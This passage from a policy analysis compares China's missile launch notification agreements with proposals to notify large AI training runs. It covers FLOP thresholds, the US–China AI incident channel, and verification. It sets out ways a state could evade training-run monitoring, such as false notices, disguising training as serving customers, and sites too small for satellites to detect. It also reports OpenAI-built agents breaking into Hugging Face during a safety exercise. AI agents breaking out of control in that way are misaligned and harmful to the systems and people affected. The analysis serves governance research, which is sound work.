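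American launch notices should become more useful to China as its warning system grows. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* refers to intelligence that China is developing the means to launch silo-based missiles on warning, before incoming warheads land. Even so, by August 2026 China had not visibly changed its policy on a standing notification agreement with Washington.

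### How the explanations compare

The table shows how well each explanation fits six pairs of countries. "Fits" means the result is what one would expect if the explanation were right, and "partly" means the evidence is mixed. "Little test" means the case provides little evidence for or against the explanation, often because nobody is known to have asked for an agreement. The Soviet column covers the years of hostility after 1960.

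| Explanation | China–Russia: agreement | China–US: none | China–India: none | China–Pakistan: none known | China–Soviet Union: none | US–Soviet Union: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of flight | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Partly |
| Intelligence cueing | Partly | Partly | Little test | Little test | Fits | Does not fit |
| Smaller, secretive force | Does not fit | Fits | Little test | Little test | Fits | Fits |
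| Fear of a bolder opponent | Fits | Partly | Does not fit | Little test | Fits | Does not fit |
| Cold War model implies hostility | Does not fit | Partly | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Contacts as reward or punishment | Fits | Partly | Little test | Little test | Fits | Little test |
| Signal of friendship | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

India's entries under "a bolder opponent" and "the Cold War model" are based on its border agreements with China, since India is not known to have sought a launch agreement with China. The American–Soviet entry under "direction" is mixed because the 1971 agreement applied only to launches in certain directions, while the 1988 agreement covered every launch.

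Several explanations fit China's decision to notify Russia by treaty and not the United States, because the two countries differ in many ways at once. Russia is a neighbor and a partner, it asked for narrower terms, and it does not sell arms to Taiwan. Comparing the two cases cannot show which difference mattered most.

The Soviet Union and Russia had nearly the same position relative to China, but only Russia reached an agreement, after relations had improved. This suggests that the political relationship mattered, although by then the 1988 agreement had also provided a model and China's missiles had changed. Russia and Pakistan are both partners of China, but only Russia had a clear need for launch notices. These comparisons suggest that China signed because a friendly government had a specific reason to ask.

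The American–Soviet agreement shows that rivals can agree if both value the notices enough, so that conclusion applies only to China. Beijing would not necessarily have to become friendly with Washington first, but it would have to see more benefit in receiving American notices or less danger in sending its own. Because the table has only two agreements and four cases without one, this is a judgment about which explanation is most plausible.

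Chinese leaders may also have considered the question less carefully than these explanations assume. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape China's nuclear relations with the United States, more than deliberate design does. American officials may regard a launch notice as a simple safety measure, while Chinese officers see a request for intelligence. In that case, Beijing could keep refusing out of habit and suspicion even if a limited agreement would now serve its interests.

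China's response to a proposed three-way launch notification agreement could help show why it notifies Russia but not the United States. In November 2026 the leaders of the three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recommends the three-way agreement as one of the more practical next steps. If China offered Washington the notices it already sends Moscow, fear of American intelligence would look less important as a reason. If it accepted the rest of the agreement but refused to notify Washington, that would confirm that who receives the notices matters more than what they contain.

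### The American share of the impasse

China can reasonably object that the United States helped create the deadlock. Washington asks for regular notices from China but is known to have sent China only one of its own, in November 2024. It also gave no clear answer to China's no-first-use proposal.

American military plans may also strengthen China's concern about giving away intelligence. In January 2025 President Donald Trump announced a large expansion of missile defenses, known as Golden Dome, and data on Chinese missiles would help an opponent design defenses against them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes Under Secretary of War Elbridge Colby on the need for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation. Chinese officers therefore have some reason to see a request for launch notices as part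 of a military competition, even if the American diplomats who made it wanted only to prevent accidents.

Washington has also asked for more intrusive measures. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Washington was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits could reveal far more than a launch notice. China may fear that accepting launch notification would bring pressure to accept site visits, though the United States would have to open its own sites too.

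The United States has also been slow to respond to a Chinese proposal. China suggested the memorandum on crisis communication in September 2026 and was eager to conclude it, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Kommersant. In mid-November, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department still disagreed about its scope. This makes it harder to blame every delay on China, though it does not show that Washington opposed the memorandum.

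American officials can reasonably answer that a launch notice does not limit anyone's arsenal, so China need not wait for the United States to disarm first, and that China could receive American notices regularly by joining the Hague Code. Mint reported that Victoria Nibarger of the State Department called China's handling of the July 2026 test "confusing and provocative".

The 2014 memorandum between China and the United States already provided for confidential notices, so a launch annex could have met China's concern about confidentiality. But the United States is not known to have offered to limit an agreement to launches in certain directions or to exempt a few launches each year, as Russia did. China has rejected a broader commitment, but nobody has publicly tested whether it would accept these narrower terms.

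## Proposals to notify large AI training runs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and the largest runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Several researchers have proposed that governments report such runs to an international body before they start, but no two governments are known to have agreed to do so. China and the United States did agree in September 2026 on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

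### What researchers have proposed

The most explicit proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote this draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Under Article IV, governments would report training runs above a FLOP threshold to a joint body before the runs start. Inspectors would then check that these medium-scale runs used only approved methods, such as those on a list, and no new algorithms.

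The treaty would forbid training runs above its limits, so governments would never announce the runs that raise the most concern. A report would show that a run stayed within the limits. Under the 1988 launch agreement, by contrast, a government may launch any missile it likes once it has given notice.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. A plain exchange of notices would suit that first stage, because it would not require anyone to stop training.

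Other proposals would require developers to get permission, a much larger concession for a state than giving notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements and finds that four require an authority's approval before training. One of the four, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), combines approval with reports on the use of computing power, a registry of chip locations and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

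This comparison has no category for one government simply notifying another. Koopmanschap and Barten left out proposals that contain only one policy, so someone may still have suggested such notice.

The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the question of whether early monitoring agreements, such as one to track the location of all AI chips, could make secret AI projects less likely. With chip tracking, governments would know where large training runs could take place, but not when one began. The agenda does not specify the terms of such an agreement.

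### Reports to a domestic regulator

Some governments have required companies to report large training runs to them, but the reports do not go to foreign governments. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The requirement also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so the Commission may learn about foreign runs, but it does not have to tell Washington or Beijing about European ones.

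President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold has remained in use, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as a standard that has emerged for additional scrutiny.

The table separates these schemes by who tells whom, and why.

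| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Planned run above a FLOP threshold | Joint international body | Keep runs within agreed limits | Researchers' proposal |
| Aguirre's plan | Request to start a run | Approving authority | Permission | Researcher's proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Regulation | In force |
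| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | US government | Oversight | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US–China channel | Serious AI incident | The other government | Warning | Agreed in September 2026, procedures not public |

An international agreement would still depend on domestic rules. A government knows when it will fire its own missile, but private companies carry out most large training runs in the United States. With the executive order no longer in force, the US government would need another way to learn the companies' plans before it could share them with other countries.

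### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. It was the first only in this series, because American and Chinese diplomats had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

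A day later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's statement still called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue".

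Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such tests apply to models that developers have already trained. Neither his remarks nor the September statements mention notice of training runs.

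It is also unclear which incidents the channel covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

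Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they agree on one, each can decide for itself what counts as serious, so American officials could infer little from Beijing's silence. The same is true of missile launches, because China gives notice of them only on a one-off basis.

Experts had proposed a similar channel before the summit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the research group IAPS, calls for a "lightweight, but formalized" way to report incidents and share information. It does not cover training runs either.

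Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

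The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two countries had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, again as part of their trade talks. Neither government is known to have published results from it. In Shenzhen, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration might see a duty to notify as such regulation, although it would not regulate anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

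### A launch and a training run compared

If a developer used 100,000 chips for a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, and each chip performed 4×10^14 operations per second in practice, the chips would together perform 4×10^19 operations per second. The run would take 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, which is roughly 7,000 times as long as the half-hour flight of an ICBM.

If the run starts on 1 March, it passes the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about three days, reaches 10^26 FLOP around 30 March and ends around 24 July. An observer who saw the site working at full power in mid-March could not tell whether the developer meant to stop at 10^26 FLOP or continue to five times that amount.

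Given these numbers, the deadline matters much less for a training notice than for a launch notice. A launch notice that arrives an hour late is useless to a radar crew, but a training notice that arrives a week late still leaves 138 days to ask questions. Updates matter more, because the developer may add chips, extend the run or abandon it after sending a notice in February.

| Feature | Missile launch | Large training run |
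|---|---|---|
| Visible from outside | Yes, soon after ignition | The building usually is; the computation is not |
| Duration | About half an hour | About 145 days in the example |
| Likely misreading | A test looks like an attack | Ordinary development looks like a secret bid for dominance |
| What a notice reveals | Time, place and kind of rocket | Computing capacity, and perhaps the site and the developer's plans |
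| Whether others would catch a false notice | Probably, with radar | Probably not without access to the chips |

Satellites can find the building in the example. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 100,000 similar chips would draw about ten times as much. Its cooling equipment distinguishes it from a warehouse but does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' requests with an existing one.

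The developer could exploit that gap with a false notice. Suppose it declares a run of 10^26 FLOP while planning 5×10^26. The declared run should end after 29 days. If the site still draws full power on day 60, the other government may become suspicious, but the developer can claim that the chips are now serving customers.

Inspectors would need access to settle the matter. They could rerun part of the declared computation and compare the results, measure the chips' power use and network traffic, or ask for cryptographic proof of what the developer trained. They would have months to do this during a large training run, whereas nobody can inspect a missile in flight. But a government that refuses to give a day's warning of a missile test is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

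A state could also avoid giving notice by using a smaller site. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and a site of that size is at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million, of which Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, would be enough for 45 runs like the one in the example. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work, but the other government would have to trust that they were.

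### What the 2009 terms would look like

China's agreement with Russia contains several concessions that the published American proposals for launch notification lack. No known proposal applies the same concessions to training runs, so the version that follows is hypothetical.

The two governments could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting all the computation that goes into one model so that a developer could not avoid reporting by splitting a run into smaller parts. A high threshold would make agreement easier because few companies would have anything to report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the threshold will rise over time for that reason.

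But a computation threshold becomes outdated in a way that the launch agreement's 2,000 km range does not. The computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7×10^26 next year and 5.6×10^25 the year after, below the threshold. A threshold raised over time to reduce the burden on companies would miss such models even sooner.

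The launch agreement also limits notices to missiles fired in certain directions. Training runs have no direction, so the negotiators would need a different limit. They could restrict notices to civilian companies, which would spare both armed forces from disclosing their projects. But that limit would be a serious weakness, because each side probably worries most about the other's military work, and a government could move a sensitive run from a company to a ministry to avoid giving notice.

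A notification agreement might also cover only the initial training of a model. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on this stage but warn that governments may later have to cover the further training that follows it, as well as the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Otherwise, a developer could make large gains through either without having to notify anyone.

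Location would be another problem. The launch agreement covers foreign launches from a party's territory and a party's own launches from abroad. The same rule for training runs would require China to report those its companies carry out in rented data centers overseas. The US Commerce Department has recently restricted that practice, so China would be telling Washington where US controls were failing.

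Allowing a country to withhold two notices a year would weaken assurance much more for training runs than for missiles, because each frontier company carries out only one or two of the largest runs a year. A country with four such companies would have four to eight runs to announce and could withhold notice of between a quarter and half of them, presumably those for its most advanced models. It might be better to let the country delay two notices until the runs had ended, so that the other side would at least learn that the models existed.

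The launch agreement's confidentiality would be easier to copy. Companies would be unlikely to accept a system that disclosed their plans to competitors, and Triolo expects the incident channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But confidentiality would also prevent other countries from checking whether the two governments were keeping their promises, just as outsiders cannot check compliance with the launch agreement.

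China and Russia meet at least once a year to discuss their launch notices. Annual meetings would be too infrequent for training runs, because a 145-day run could begin and end between two meetings. Quarterly meetings would allow at least one discussion during most runs of that length. The AI dialogue could host them without a new institution, although events in the trade talks could then disrupt them.

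### Chinese objections that would carry over

The objection that notices reveal capability would be stronger for training runs than it is for missiles. If a notice gave the total FLOP and the start and end dates, anyone could divide the total by the run's length to get the average computing speed, which in the example is 4×10^19 operations per second. An American analyst who knew the type of chip could then estimate how many China had assembled, and from that how well export controls were working.

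China could disclose less, for example only that a run would exceed 10^26 FLOP and start in March. This would conceal China's computing capacity fairly well, but the United States would not be able to tell whether the run was slightly above the threshold or fifty times above it.

Beijing would also fear that a notice would help American intelligence. A missile launch notice lets foreign ships collect data on a half-hour flight, but a training notice that named a data center would give hackers 145 days to break into it. Sending the notice afterward solves this problem for missiles but would not for training runs, because the finished model stays on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it.

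Some Western proposals would add to this suspicion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses a regime in which countries deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, and suggests a ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Chinese officers who read that would have reason to treat a request for the sites and dates of training runs as a request for targets. Leaving the location out of the notice would partly address this concern, though the United States could probably guess the site from satellite images.

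Notification of AI training runs would also be tied to other disputes, with chips playing much the same role that Taiwan plays in military talks. The United States announced new chip export curbs days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue takes place under the trade mechanism, a breakdown over chips could easily end it.

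The Brookings paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping the exchange of information on AI risks separate from talks on export controls. This separation would be sensible for training notices but hard to maintain, because every notice would contain information about chips.

The direction in which missiles fly is the only explanation for China's choice that would not apply at all to AI training runs. A model trained anywhere can affect people in any country with an internet connection, so neither government could regard the other's runs as affecting only other countries.

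### Whether the analogy misleads

Critics could fairly object that training runs and missile launches pose different dangers. A radar officer has minutes to tell a missile test from an attack, but no commander has to decide within half an hour whether to retaliate against a data center. A training run also creates the capability that the other side fears, so a message that a rival is about to train its largest model yet may confirm that fear and lead the recipient to speed up its own work.

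A cyberattack by an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control is a closer parallel to a missile alarm than a training run is, because the victim could mistake it for a deliberate attack by a foreign state. According to VOA's report on the incident channel, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Notice of the training run that produced those models would not have warned anyone of the attack. If a similar attack hit a Chinese company, a quick message through an incident channel could explain what had happened.

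Scher and colleagues would consider notice too weak, because they argue that governments must stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, and advance notice alone does not stop a training run.

Supporters can reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect that, under a voluntary system, each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. Regular notices would give both governments a baseline against which a large new data center with no declared purpose would stand out. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as a training run, find out what their own companies were doing and appoint offices to exchange the messages, all of which any stricter agreement would also require.

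The history of launch notices partly supports these proposals, since the simple 1988 agreement outlasted the more ambitious plan for a joint data center. But governments don't yet have a way to check each other's training runs as they check missile launches with radar. Without one, regular notices could give a government false confidence that it knew about all of its rival's large runs.

That is a reason to start with notices that reveal little and that others can partly check. Each government could report the approximate training compute of models its companies had already released. Outside researchers estimate such figures, so they could spot a gross misstatement. These notices would not warn of runs in progress or cover models that developers kept secret, but they would show whether the two governments could agree on definitions and send each other accurate messages.
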